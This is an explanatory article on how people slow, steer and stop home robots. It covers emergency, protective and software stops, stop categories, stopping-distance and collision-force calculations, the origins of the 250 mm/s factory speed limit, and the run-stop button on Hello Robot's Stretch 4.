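# Speed Limits, Remote Operators and Emergency Stop Buttons on Home Robots

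## How people slow, steer and stop a home robot

A home robot is a machine with motors, sensors and software that moves through a home or handles the things in it. Robot vacuum cleaners are the familiar kind. Newer home robots are bigger, have at least one arm, roll on wheels or walk on legs, and do chores such as tidying up or carrying laundry. Under *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), a safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), these newer machines count as "mobile servant robots", which travel to serve people, for instance by handling objects.

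Many of the robots that companies sell or hire out in 2026 run partly on their own software and partly under the control of a person somewhere else. 1X, which makes a humanoid called NEO, and Tau Robotics, which works in San Francisco, both rely on such people. Steering a robot from a distance over a radio or network link is called teleoperation, and the person who does it, watching through the robot's cameras, is the remote operator. The robot's software, the remote operator and anyone at home can each start or stop the robot. Their commands reach the motors by different routes, and the route largely determines how effective a speed limit or a stop button is.

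### From a command to a motor

When a home robot carries a cup from the sofa to the kitchen on its own, its cameras and distance sensors supply a picture of the room. A program called the planner computes a path, then uses it to set a speed and direction for the next fraction of a second, such as 0.5 metres per second straight ahead. The motion controller, a lower layer of software, converts these into a turning rate for each wheel. A motor driver, the circuit between the battery and the motor, receives that rate and sets the current that turns the wheel. The cycle typically repeats many times a second.

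Engineers can limit a robot's speed by capping the requested speed before it reaches the motion controller, so that a request for 0.5 m/s becomes 0.3 m/s. ISO calls restrictions of this sort on speed, force or space "software limits". Engineers can also add a separate monitor that measures how fast the wheels turn and stops the robot above a set speed. Only the monitor helps if the motion controller is faulty, because it checks the wheels' actual speed.

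A limit on driving speed alone does not limit how fast the arm moves. ISO defines a safety-related speed limit for a particular point on the robot's body, and it adds the velocity of the moving parts to that of the body. If the base rolls at 0.3 m/s while the arm swings forward at 0.5 m/s, the hand travels at 0.8 m/s.

A remote operator can also make the robot carry the same cup. The robot's computer compresses the camera picture and sends it through the household's Wi-Fi and the internet to the operator's screen, which shows the room as it was a moment earlier. The operator pushes a joystick or moves a hand-held controller, and the resulting commands travel back over the network. In a simple design, they go directly to the motion controller, and the rest of the chain is the same as before. Because these commands bypass the planner, a speed cap inside the planner does not slow the operator,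 but a cap at the entrance to the motion controller limits commands from both. The network connection can also drop halfway through a movement. The usual protection is a watchdog, a timer that stops the robot when an expected signal fails to arrive.

Software and a human operator often control a robot together. ISO distinguishes between manual mode, in which a person operates the robot directly (for example, by teleoperation), autonomous mode, and semi-autonomous mode, in which a person partially intervenes. Its example of semi-autonomous mode is a robot that corrects a person's chosen path to avoid a collision. Shared control is a broader term for arrangements in which software handles part of the motion, such as balance, while a person directs the rest. The software may slow or alter a movement that the remote operator commanded, and someone watching the robot probably won't know which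 of the two produced what they see.

The person in the room usually has the best view of a toddler or a dog near the wheels, but how their command reaches the motors depends on the control they use. A tap on "pause" in a phone app goes over Wi-Fi, in some designs through the company's servers, to the robot's computer, where a program sets the target speed to zero. A spoken "stop" takes a similar route after speech recognition. A button on the robot's body is more direct, but how direct depends on the wiring. Some buttons only send a signal to the computer, while others that look the same open the circuit that powers the motor drivers, so they still work after the computer has frozen.

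ISO's vocabulary defines the "operator" as the person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot, and a "user" as either the operator or whoever benefits from the service. A customer who reads on the sofa while somebody in another city drives the robot is a user, but has the job of stopping it only if the company designates them as an operator.

A remote operator and a customer will eventually give a robot opposite orders, such as when the operator pushes the joystick forward while the customer taps "pause". With ordinary software, the outcome depends on which command the programmers ranked higher. *Robotics*, ISO's 2024 draft of a new safety standard for service robots, has a clause on robots with multiple command devices. ISO has already set the emergency stop's priority relative to other commands.

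### Emergency stops, protective stops and software stops

An emergency stop is a stop that a person starts, that overrides every other command, and that lasts until someone resets it by hand. It must also meet the engineering requirements in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), which covers emergency stops on machines in general. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, and it must be available at all times and in every operating mode. On a teleoperated robot, that would include when a remote operator is driving.

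ISO also requires designers to make an emergency stop that people can press without first considering the consequences. Somebody who sees an arm swing towards a child should not have to work out whether the robot will drop its load or topple over. This seems achievable on a low, wheeled robot with a light arm, but it is much harder on a robot that needs power to stay upright. ISO exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

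A protective stop is one that the machine starts itself when something triggers a sensor or a monitored limit. On a home robot, the trigger might be a laser scanner that detects a leg half a metre ahead, or a joint that meets unexpected resistance. ISO calls the zone in which an intrusion causes this stop the "protective stop space", and the zone can change shape as the robot moves. The advantage of a protective stop is that nobody has to be paying attention. However, it is limited by the sensor's field of view. A scanner that sweeps a single plane at ankle height will miss a head bent over the robot's arm.

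Protective stops and emergency stops also end differently. ISHN, a workplace safety trade magazine, describes a monitored stop for factory robots after which automatic operation resumes once the person leaves the shared workspace. ABB's *What is a safety stop or protective stop?*, part of the manual for a small two-armed factory robot, includes no recovery procedure beyond restoring power to the motors. An emergency stop must never end automatically.

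A software stop is a stop or pause command that the robot's ordinary control software or firmware carries out, with no certified reliability. Examples include pause buttons in apps, voice commands and some physical buttons. When the software is working properly, a software stop may halt the robot as fast as any other method. But a fault in that same software may be the reason someone needs to stop the robot, and the fault could also prevent the stop from working.

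Makers of factory robots publish failure rates for their stop functions. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, a table in the Korean company's robot arm manual, gives the rate of dangerous failures as 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the emergency stop, or about one in 35 million hours, and 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the protective stop, or about one in 5.6 million hours. Standards sort such rates into grades called performance levels. A software stop comes with no such failure rate, though it might be very reliable.

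Safety engineers treat the red emergency stop button as secondary to other safeguards. ISO classes it as a complementary measure and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for safeguards. Leuze, a German maker of safety sensors, ranks it below technical protective measures because a person has to trigger it. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of workplace rules, requires every robot system to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

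People also need a way to stop the robot when nothing is wrong. ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 standard for industrial robots, lists a "normal stop" alongside the emergency and protective stops. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, explains that the normal stop is meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. The standard does not apply to consumer products, but the reasoning applies well enough to home robots. Someone who wants quiet for a phone call should be able to use an ordinary pause command instead of the emergency stop button.

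### What a stop does to the motors

Engineers sort the electrical meanings of "stop" into numbered stop categories. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines each category.

A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. The *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, describes it as an uncontrolled stop in which each joint brakes as fast as possible and the arm can leave its programmed path. If somebody hits the button while a robot is putting a plate into a cupboard, the joints brake and the plate may swing a few centimetres sideways into the door. An electric arm without brakes can drop under gravity when the power is cut. Leuze points out the same problem in compressed-air systems, where an unbraked vertical axis can still drop after a safe shutdown of the air supply.

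A category 1 stop uses the robot's motors to brake and then cuts their power. A robot rolling down the hall with a tray of glasses would slow down smoothly along its path, and its motors would lose power once it stood still. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a passage from the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, describes a stop in which the motors do the braking and the controller removes the power after about one second. This makes the halt gentler, but the motors stay live for that second, under the control of electronics that may be part of the problem.

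A category 2 stop brings the robot to rest and leaves the power on. If someone halts a robot that has just lifted a pan of hot soup, the powered arm can hold the pan level, whereas a category 0 stop could tip it. But powered motors can move again on the next command or fault. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the German sensor maker wenglor, category 2 may not be used for a shutdown in the event of danger. Doosan Robotics likewise limits its emergency stop to the two stop types that remove power, while its protective stop can also use the type that leaves it on.

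Actual products do not always fit the stop categories neatly. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button*, a 2026 manual page for a mobile robot, describes a button that halts the drive motors immediately but keeps their torque on so that the robot does not slide on slopes. This is close to a category 2 stop, although it is labelled an emergency stop. The reason is fair, because a heavy robot rolling down a ramp is also a hazard, and ISO requires that an emergency stop create no additional hazards.

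On factory arms too, the label on a stop button is weak evidence of what the motors will do. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) reports that the stops on its three test robots did not exactly match the standard's categories. On the UR10e, an arm from Universal Robots, the emergency stop was a category 1 stop that keeps to the planned path, and the stop for external safeguards was category 2. Only the robot's own detection of a fault or an exceeded limit could trigger a category 0 stop.

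### Why an emergency stop stays on

The red emergency stop button on most machines locks in place when pressed, which engineers call latching. ROBOTIS's button, for example, pops up again only when somebody twists it clockwise. ISO requires the stop to hold until a person deliberately resets it at the device, and no start command may take effect before then. The reset itself must not start the machine either. Restarting the robot therefore takes two separate actions, releasing the button and then giving a new command.

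On a remotely operated robot, a latching emergency stop lets a person in the room overrule the remote operator, because the joystick has no effect until somebody in the room releases the button. If the button did not latch, a customer might press it to halt the robot just short of a sleeping cat that is below the camera's view, and the remote operator, seeing no reason for the stop, would naturally push the joystick again. A pause command in an app gives the person in the room the same power only if the remote operator cannot cancel it.

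*Intended resetting*, an explanation by the Japanese switch maker IDEC, cites ISO's rule that a machine's instructions must tell people to find out why somebody pressed the emergency stop button before they release it. IDEC also notes that the standard requires resets to be intentional but does not require designers to prevent unintended ones. In factories, each worker can put a padlock on the pressed button to keep it from being released. Key-operated buttons used to serve this purpose, but ISO now advises against them because a key left in the button can injure the hand that strikes it. Families are unlikely to padlock their robots, so a young child can twist the button back, and then only the need for a separate start command keeps the robot from moving.

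### How far the robot travels before it stands still

However good the stop, the robot keeps moving for a while after the danger appears. For a wheeled robot driving in a straight line, the distance is

d = v(t_person + t_signal) + v²/2a

Here d is the stopping distance in metres, counted from the moment the danger becomes visible, and v is the robot's speed in metres per second. The person needs t_person seconds to notice the danger and press the button, and the brakes begin to act t_signal seconds after the press. The braking deceleration a is how much speed the robot loses each second, in metres per second squared.

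The first part of the formula is the distance the robot travels at full speed before it starts braking. The second part is the distance it travels while braking. A robot that slows evenly from v to zero takes v/a seconds and averages v/2, so it travels v²/2a.

The table assumes that a person takes 1.0 second to notice a problem and press the stop button, the signal takes 0.1 second, and the robot brakes at 1 m/s². These values are illustrative and were not measured on any robot. The highest speed, 1.4 m/s, is a normal adult walking pace.

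| Speed (m/s) | Travel while the person reacts (m) | Travel while the signal is under way (m) | Travel while braking (m) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| 1.4 | 1.40 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 2.52 |

At all three speeds the delay before braking accounts for most of the distance: about 90 per cent at 0.25 m/s, 79 per cent at 0.6 and 61 per cent at 1.4. Braking catches up because it grows with the square of the speed, but with these inputs it would overtake the delay only above 2.2 m/s. For a slow robot, then, better brakes buy very little. Doubling the deceleration at 0.6 m/s saves 9 centimetres. Limiting the same robot to 0.25 m/s beforehand saves 53, and does so whether or not anybody is quick with the button. (A lower speed also softens the blow if the robot does hit someone.)

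The assumed reaction time of one second is optimistic, since it fits someone who is watching with a hand near the button. If the only button is on the robot's body and the person needs three seconds to reach it, a robot moving at 0.6 m/s travels about 2 metres before it stops, which is the full length of free floor in many living rooms. For a remote operator, network delay adds to the stopping time twice, first when the picture travels to the operator and again when the command travels back.

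A protective stop is triggered by a sensor, so it doesn't depend on a person's reaction time. Under Microsoft's workplace rules, pressure-sensitive safety mats should respond within 100 milliseconds. With a sensor that fast and everything else unchanged, the stopping distances fall to 0.08, 0.30 and 1.26 metres. Braking now accounts for most of the distance at the two higher speeds, and for more than three quarters of it at 1.4 m/s. Better brakes therefore help here, up to the point where hard braking tips a tall robot over.

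The formula covers only how far the base travels. An arm can keep swinging after the wheels have stopped, and a legged robot that loses power falls rather than braking to a halt.

### Four questions to ask of any home robot

A red button in a product photograph therefore settles rather little. Four questions get further, and they apply to every robot in the cases that follow:

1. Who can stop the robot?
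2. By what path does the command travel?
3. What does the robot's body do next?
4. What does the maker or a standard promise about it?

*Care-O-bot 4 Safety* describes three ways to stop Care-O-bot 4, a service robot from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA. Anyone within reach can press one of two emergency stop buttons, on the front and rear of the torso. Whoever holds the wireless control can press its red button to stop the robot by radio from a distance. Laser scanners in the base, which cover the full circle around the robot, also stop it automatically when an obstacle comes near. The page does not describe how the torso buttons are wired to the motors. It states that the robot stops immediately but names no stop category, so a reader cannot tell whether a raised arm would hold its position under power or depend on its brakes. It also gives no failure rate and cites no standard.

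## Slow speed as protection, from factory arms to learned controllers

A speed limit gives people time to step aside or reach a stop button, and it reduces the force of a collision if they do neither. Factory engineers began writing such limits into standards in the 1980s, when programmers had to work within reach of powerful robot arms. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) reported that robots had killed ten people in Japan by the end of 1987 and two in the United States by 1989. The industry settled on a limit of 250 millimetres per second, though there is little evidence for that number. The rule also assumes that a trained person is watching the arm with a stop control in hand, so it may not suit a kitchen.

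### The 250 mm/s rule and the enabling device

A factory arm usually works behind a fence, but someone has to go inside to teach it the job. The programmer switches the robot to manual mode and steers the arm from point to point with a teach pendant, a hand-held control unit, while the robot stores the positions. In manual mode the arm may move at no more than 250 mm/s, less than a fifth of walking pace. Hyundai Robotics' *Main Safety Functions*, part of a robot manual, applies this limit to every part of the robot, including the elbow, and not just the tip of the tool.

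ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1992) defines reduced speed as a speed slow enough to give people time to withdraw from a dangerous movement or stop the robot. ISO also treats the limit as a safety function, like the emergency stop. If any single component fails, the limit must keep working or the robot must end up in a safe condition. An ordinary speed setting in an app does not guarantee either outcome.

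The programmer also holds an enabling device, a switch that lets the robot move only while held in one particular position. On a three-position switch this is the middle one, so the robot stops if the programmer lets go, for example by fainting or dropping the pendant, and also if they clench their fist in fright. *Examining Robot Safety Standards*, an article from the US robotics trade association A3, explains that a robot in manual mode needs both the reduced speed and the enabling device when the fence gate is open. Holding the switch doesn't start movement, which takes a separate command. Because the programmer's hand is already on the switch, they lose no time looking for a button to stop the robot.

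All of this works because the person in danger is holding the switch. When a remote operator drives a robot through a customer's home, the customer is the one in danger but has no switch to release when they jump back from the arm. The operator could hold an enabling device that stops the robot when they let go, but they would first have to notice the danger in a delayed camera picture.

### Where the figure came from

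The Robotic Industries Association published the 250 mm/s limit in its 1986 American safety standard, written as 10 inches or 25 centimetres per second. The standard required the limit to hold for each axis of the robot even after any single foreseeable malfunction. ISO proposed the same figure but measured it at the flange where the tool attaches, so the tip of a long tool could still swing faster than the limit.

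Etherton (1987), of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency for research on workplace safety, gave the reasoning behind the limit in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*. At 25 cm/s, people could supposedly recognise a hazard and react before an arm that moved unexpectedly crushed them against a fixed object. Helander and Karwan (1987) called the figure "clearly arbitrary" in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, a report to NIOSH, and noted that members of the American standards committee had recognised this too. The figure may have been chosen mostly because it is about ten inches per second, a round number.

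Other bodies chose lower speeds. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, drafted a limit of 6 inches (15 cm) per second based on industry experience and foreign recommendations. Japan's safety association recommended 14 cm per second based on a 1984 experiment, in which Sugimoto and colleagues gave eleven people a button that was supposed to raise a robot arm. When they pressed it, the arm came towards them instead, and they had to let go to stop it.

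Helander and Karwan report that the participants took 0.53 seconds on average. They added two standard deviations to cover nearly everyone, which gave 1.42 seconds. An arm moving at 14 cm/s travels just under 20 cm in that time. The researchers assumed that a programmer keeps their face 20 to 30 cm from the arm to see it clearly, so the arm would stop just short of even the closest face. At 25 cm/s it would travel 35.5 cm, far enough to hit a face anywhere in that range.

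### How people reacted to unexpected movement

In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987), nine men aged 20 to 60 watched a robot arm travel back and forth to a target. On three random movements out of the 20 to 30 in each trial, the arm went past the target and the man had to hit an emergency button. The men reacted faster when the arm moved faster, taking about 250 milliseconds at 45 cm/s compared with about 400 milliseconds at 15 cm/s, but the arm still overran farther, by 10.9 cm compared with 6 cm.

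Tripling the speed less than doubled the overrun, because a fast overshoot is easier to see. Going from 15 to 25 cm/s added only about 1.5 cm. On these numbers 25 cm/s looks reasonable, though they come from men who had practised, knew the arm would misbehave, and had nothing else to do. Helander and colleagues said the results were difficult to interpret for safety and did not recommend a speed.

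Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, tested less favourable conditions on five students and four industrial workers. The arm travelled further before they stopped it when they had a more demanding task to do at the same time, when the light was very dim (10 lux), and when the movement began at the edge of their vision. Increasing the light above 100 lux made no difference. Beauchamp recommended that a robot without a dead-man switch, which stops the machine when released, move at no more than 17 cm/s near people. The conditions that slowed people down are ordinary at home, as when somebody is chopping onions with their back half turned or crossing the hall at night.

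A person may also fail to notice the movement at all, in which case reaction times measured in the laboratory are no use. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) raises this possibility about technicians whose work already takes up their attention.

Even for people who do react, the button's size and position make a small difference. Collins timed how long twelve young men took to move a hand from a touch pad to an emergency stop button on the same pendant. The averages ranged from 0.11 seconds for a large button on the front to 0.17 seconds for a small one on the side. An arm moving at 25 cm/s travels 1.5 cm further in that extra time. It would travel much further while someone crossed the room to reach a button.

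People also stand closer to a slow arm, which can cancel the benefit of the lower speed. In an experiment by Nagamachi that Helander and Karwan describe, people stood as close to an approaching arm as they considered safe. The median distance was 19.5 cm when the arm moved at 46 cm/s and 1.3 cm when it moved at 14 cm/s. The fast arm would have covered its gap in about 0.4 seconds and the slow one in about 0.1, so the people near the slow arm had less time to react. However, they were students in a laboratory and may have trusted the experimenters not to let the arm hit them.

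Karwowski, Parsaei and colleagues (1992), in *Estimation of Safe Distance from the Robot Arm*, also let people choose their distance, with arms moving at 10 to 50 cm/s. Participants felt least endangered at 10 cm/s and hardly distinguished between speeds from 20 to 40 cm/s. Karwowski and colleagues put the safe slow speed somewhere between 10 and 20 cm/s and wanted the 25 cm/s recommendation redefined. Feeling safe is a questionable basis for a limit, but it influences where people put their hands. *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports on 56 people who worked beside a robot arm in virtual reality. Their surprise and fear rose with the arm's speed, while their behaviour and performance changed less.

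None of these experimenters endorsed 250 mm/s, and those who proposed their own limits chose lower ones. The samples were small, mostly young and mostly male, so the figures of 140 and 170 mm/s are only rough. Any limit based on reaction time offers little protection to a family that isn't watching the robot.

### From speed to force

If nobody reacts and the robot hits someone, its kinetic energy at impact is ½mv², where m is its mass in kilograms and v its speed in metres per second. A 30 kg robot moving at a walking pace of 1.4 m/s has about 29 joules, the same as if it had fallen 10 cm. At 0.7 m/s it has about 7 joules, and at 0.25 m/s it has less than 1.

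How much this hurts depends on what the robot hits and how far that part of the body can give way. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for factory robots that share a workspace with people, treats the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision. Setting the two energies equal gives ½μv² = F²/2k, and solving for speed gives the limit:

v ≤ F_max / √(kμ), where μ = 1 / (1/m_R + 1/m_H) and m_R = M/2 + m_L

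- v is the speed of the robot relative to the person, in metres per second.
- F_max is the largest force allowed on that part of the body, in newtons.
- k is the stiffness of the body part, in newtons per metre.
- μ is the reduced mass, which combines the masses of the robot and the body part in kilograms.
- m_R is the effective mass of the robot and m_H the mass of the body part.
- M is the mass of the robot's moving parts and m_L the mass of its load.

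In this model the peak force is proportional to speed. Driving at half the speed quarters the energy but only halves the force.

Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, calculated the speed limit for a KUKA LBR iiwa, a light factory arm. The arm's mass is 23.9 kg, and its effective mass is half of that, 11.95 kg. They assumed a blow to the chest, with m_H = 40 kg and k = 25,000 N/m, which makes the reduced mass 9.2 kg. The specification allows a pressure of 2.4 million N/m² on the chest, or 240 N over a contact area of 1 cm². The speed limit is then 240 / √(25,000 × 9.2), or 0.50 m/s. They ran the arm at 0.42 m/s to be conservative, and the formula predicts a force of about 202 N at that speed.

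The arm's full speed was 1 m/s, so it had to slow down before anyone came within reach. A depth camera tracked the person's head and upper body, and the researchers calculated how far away the person must be when the arm begins to react. For a complete stop from full speed they added three distances:

- The person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s during the 0.10 seconds that the arm takes to react and the 0.43 seconds that it takes to brake, which is 0.85 m.
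- The arm covers 0.10 m before it begins to brake.
- The arm covers another 0.22 m while braking.

The total is 1.17 m, and the person's walking accounts for nearly three quarters of it. The same method gave 0.73 m for slowing from 1 to 0.42 m/s and 0.60 m for stopping from 0.42 m/s. The arm slowed down when someone came within 1.33 m, the sum of the two, which left 0.60 m for stopping if needed.

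The 0.73 m distance may be slightly too short. Svarny and colleagues counted only the difference between the two speeds, but an arm that slows at a constant rate from 1 to 0.42 m/s travels about 10 cm farther than their calculation implies. The extra distance would matter only if the arm were moving straight at the person.

The specification permits no such contact with the head. Of the protective arrangements tested, the one that finished the task fastest stopped the arm whenever the head came within 0.60 m and only slowed it for the rest of the body. A home robot could use the same scheme, moving slowly near hands and stopping for faces. But neither the camera nor the software was safety-rated, and a toddler's head is often where the program is designed to find an adult's hand.

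### Measured collisions

In their 2022 study of soft robot skins, Svarny and colleagues compared the formula with 2,250 measured collisions. They drove three arms into a force sensor that imitated the back of a hand. In some collisions the sensor was fixed in place, like a hand against a wall, and in others it could slide away on rails. Some arms were covered in AIRSKIN, air-filled pads that can trigger a stop when pressed. They also tested the pads as plain padding, with the trigger disconnected.

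The table gives the average change in peak force compared with the same arm without pads.

| Arm | What the pads did | Fixed hand | Free hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e | Padding only | −6% | −40% |
| UR10e | Triggered a category 2 stop | −10% | −39% |
| UR10e | Triggered a category 1 emergency stop | −56% | not tested |
| KUKA iiwa | Padding only | −32% | −46% |
| KUKA iiwa | Triggered a category 1 stop | −35% | not tested |
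| KUKA iiwa | Triggered a category 0 stop | −40% | −45% |

When the hand could move away, triggering a stop gave no protection beyond the padding's. When the hand was fixed, the type of stop mattered a great deal on the UR10e. Both stops began equally quickly, so the difference came from how the arm behaved afterwards. With the category 2 stop, the arm generally bounced back from the hand. The emergency stop more than halved the impact but left the arm pressing on the hand, though with less than the 140 N the specification allows for lasting contact.

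For a fixed hand and the UR10e, the formula gives a limit of 0.26 m/s, almost exactly the old factory limit. That figure uses the 280 N allowed in the first half second. If the arm keeps pressing for longer, the 140 N limit applies and the permitted speed drops to 0.13 m/s. The formula's limit is often lower than necessary, and in some of the tests the arm could move at four times the calculated speed without exceeding the force limit. But the results varied so much with the direction of impact and the stop settings that the paper calls measurements on the actual installation indispensable.

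Padding is therefore worth having on a home robot, whatever its speed limit. AIRSKIN costs €9,000 to €16,000 per arm, which is a lot for a household product. A passive soft cover gives the same protection against a free impact, but it can't release a trapped hand.

### Three places to set the limit

A company can make its home robot move slowly by limiting the operator's commands, the timing of the motions a learned controller plans, or the motors.

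The simplest method is to limit the operator's command, so that pushing the joystick all the way gives, say, 0.3 m/s instead of 1 m/s. NimbRo, a robotics team at the University of Bonn, caps its operators' commands this way. In *Tortoise and the Hare Robot* (Rea, Rahmani and colleagues, 2017), people steered a remote robot through an obstacle course with different speed and acceleration settings. With a lower top speed, they had fewer collisions and a lower workload, and took only slightly longer. This makes sense, since if the operator sees the room 0.3 seconds late, a robot moving at 0.6 m/s is already 18 cm past where it appears to be, while one moving at 0.25 m/s is only 7.5 cm past.

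A speed cap on the joystick doesn't limit the robot when its own software is in control. Increasingly, that software is a learned controller, a neural network that engineers train on recordings of people doing the task by teleoperation. The controller tends to move the robot at the speed of those recordings. Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the humanoid Atlas, describes one it built with the Toyota Research Institute. The network uses camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction to predict 48 actions, which cover the next 1.6 seconds. The robot usually carries out 24 of them, or 0.8 seconds' worth, before the network predicts again.

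Each action comes with a time at which the robot should perform it, so engineers can change the speed by spacing the actions closer together or further apart, without retraining the network. Boston Dynamics ran its controllers 1.5 to 2 times faster than the original demonstrations without much loss of performance, though it notes that the dynamics of a task can rule this out. The company reports only on speeding up, and slowing down isn't automatically safe even though it uses the same arithmetic.

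At half speed, a batch of 24 actions takes 1.6 seconds instead of 0.8. Unless the engineers also shorten the batch, the robot goes twice as long before it uses a new picture. If a child steps into its path just after it has planned, the robot may not respond until the next plan, unless a separate protective stop halts it first. The network also receives a history of recent observations, in which a slow-moving arm may look unlike anything in its training data.

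Some tasks fail at low speed because objects fall just as fast when the robot moves slowly. Placing a part on a shelf or pulling out a bin should work at almost any pace, since the robot can pause halfway without causing a problem. Atlas's test stand also spreads a tablecloth and flips a barstool. A cloth that needs a flick to open will land in a heap if the flick is slow, and a stool that needs momentum to tip over will fall back. The same problem affects tossing a sock into a basket, flipping a pancake, catching a cup that slips from the gripper, and any step in which a walking robot must get its foot down before it topples. A maker could exclude these tasks in slow mode or find another way to do them, but shouldn't simply let the robot attempt them at half speed.

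The last point where a limit can be applied is the motor firmware, the small program in each motor driver. Every command passes through it, whether it comes from an operator, a learned controller or a faulty planner, so a cap here is the hardest to bypass. However, each driver measures only the speed of its own joint. If an arm is stretched out to 0.8 m, the shoulder must turn no faster than about 18 degrees per second to keep the hand below 0.25 m/s. With the arm folded so that the hand is 0.3 m from the shoulder, the same cap holds the hand to 0.09 m/s, which is needlessly slow. If several joints turn at once, their speeds can add up and push the hand over the limit. Slowing one joint but not the others also changes the arm's path, perhaps sending it into the table. And a cap strict enough for a living room could stop a legged robot from moving its foot in time to catch its balance.

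A robot can have speed limits in more than one place. Standard Bots' *Safety*, from the manual for the RO1 robot arm, describes several levels of limits on both the joints and the tip of the tool, and the lowest one always applies. Changing the settings requires a PIN. The default for the tip is 0.75 m/s, which the company considers safe for most work alongside people. That is three times the factory limit for manual mode, and a heavier load or a sharper tool may require a lower limit. On Atlas, the control interface is another convenient place for a limit, because learned controllers and remote operators both use it. A limit there could account for the position of the whole arm.

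Putting a speed limit in any of these places does not make it safety-rated. Ordinary firmware can have bugs too, so the limit still needs a separate speed monitor as a backup.

### What a slow robot can still do

Clamping is the most serious danger that remains at low speed, because a motor that keeps pushing squeezes a trapped finger just as hard at 5 cm/s as at 50 cm/s. When Svarny and colleagues disabled both the skin and the force sensing on the KUKA iiwa, it pressed on a fixed sensor with more than 500 N even at low speeds. Their 255 kg industrial arm stayed below 280 N when it hit a sensor that could slide away, even without padding and at up to 0.6 m/s. When the sensor was fixed, the arm exceeded 500 N in one direction at speeds above 0.30 m/s, although its skin triggered a stop. A home robot that closes a drawer or backs towards a wall needs limits on both force and speed, and a way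 to free a trapped person.

Speed limits also take no account of what the robot is holding. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns that even a harmless-looking arm that lifts only 3 kg can be used in very dangerous applications. A robot carrying a kettle can pour boiling water on someone's foot if its gripper tilts, however slowly the robot is driving. A knife is dangerous at low speed because its contact area is so small. The calculation for the KUKA arm allowed 0.50 m/s for 1 cm² of contact, but the same formula would allow only 0.005 m/s for a 1 mm² knife tip, which is too slow to be useful.

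Robots can also drop things or fall over. A 2 kg pan that slips from a gripper 1 metre up lands with about 20 joules of energy. If a 30 kg robot topples and its centre of mass drops 0.7 m, it releases about 206 joules, more than 200 times its kinetic energy at 0.25 m/s. Even a wheeled robot that never tips over can trip someone if it comes up slowly and quietly behind them and they step back.

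## Hello Robot's Stretch and its run-stop button

Stretch 4 is a wheeled robot with a single arm from Hello Robot, a company in Martinez, California. It went on sale in May 2026 for $29,950, mainly to researchers and developers. It is 160 cm tall and its base is 43 cm wide, according to Hello Robot's data sheet, *Stretch 4* (2026). The arm slides up and down a mast and telescopes outwards by 55 cm, and three wheels let the base drive in any direction without turning first. Fortune (2026) describes the robot fetching a bottle of water and holding it out for a person to drink through a straw. This brings the gripper close to the person's face, and some of the people who most need such help cannot push it away.

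### What a tap on the head does

The run-stop is a lit button on the side of the robot's head. According to Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide*, one tap disables motion and makes the light flash once a second, and holding the button down for more than two seconds enables motion again. A person in a hurry can stop the robot with a slap, and someone who later brushes against the button won't restart it. Hello Robot does not describe what happens if a frightened person holds the button down for three seconds when trying to stop the robot.

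Tapping the run-stop button puts the motors of the base, lift and arm into what Hello Robot calls a "Safety Mode", which blocks the motion controller in firmware. The command doesn't depend on the planner or the household Wi-Fi, so it should still work when the main computer has frozen. But the firmware that carries it out presumably runs on motor control boards, and Hello Robot tells researchers to be prepared for faults such as the failure of one of these boards.

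Hello Robot describes the run-stop as "not equivalent to an Emergency Stop" on industrial equipment and makes no safety guarantee for it. So the button is a software stop, though it has a short path to the motors.

The run-stop is also easier to reset than an emergency stop, which has to hold until somebody releases it at the device. Stretch 4 starts up with motion enabled, so turning the robot off and on apparently clears a run-stop. On earlier Stretch models, software could clear it too. When olaghattas, a user of Hello Robot's forum, asked how to switch the run-stop on and off remotely, the reply pointed to a software service that does both. Hello Robot's tutorial for earlier models also listed a setting that determined whether the run-stop could disable the motors at all. The Stretch 4 guides don't specify whether a remote operator can release a stop that someone in the room has pressed,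 so anyone who plans to let another person drive the robot through their home should test this first.

### How it differs from cutting the power

A run-stop leaves the battery connected and the electronics running. The joints, including the lift, stop driving and become backdrivable, so a person can push them by hand. Hello Robot's *Quick Start Guide* recommends using the run-stop to roll the robot to another room. When the power goes off, however, a mechanical brake locks the lift so that the arm cannot drop.

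If the arm comes down on a hand resting on a table, the run-stop is clearly a better control than the power button for freeing the person. After a run-stop, the person or a helper can push the arm back up. After a power cut, the brake holds the arm in place on top of the hand until somebody has held down a release button in the shoulder for at least four seconds, and the release works only with the battery installed. The power button is also slow. A single press starts a shutdown that can take up to 60 seconds, and forcing the robot off requires holding the button for about six seconds.

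Hello Robot explains in a tutorial that, on earlier models, the wheels and arm move freely in Safety Mode while the lift "floats", its motor pushing just hard enough to cancel the arm's weight. The motor keeps working during the stop, so a fault in its driver could in principle let the arm sink or push it upwards. The Stretch 4 guides do not specify whether the new lift floats too.

Whether the gripper keeps hold of an object during a run-stop depends on a setting. Hello Robot lets owners configure some joints to hold their position, and gives the wrist and gripper under a heavy load as an example. Holding on is better when the gripper is carrying a pan of soup, but worse when somebody's finger is caught in it.

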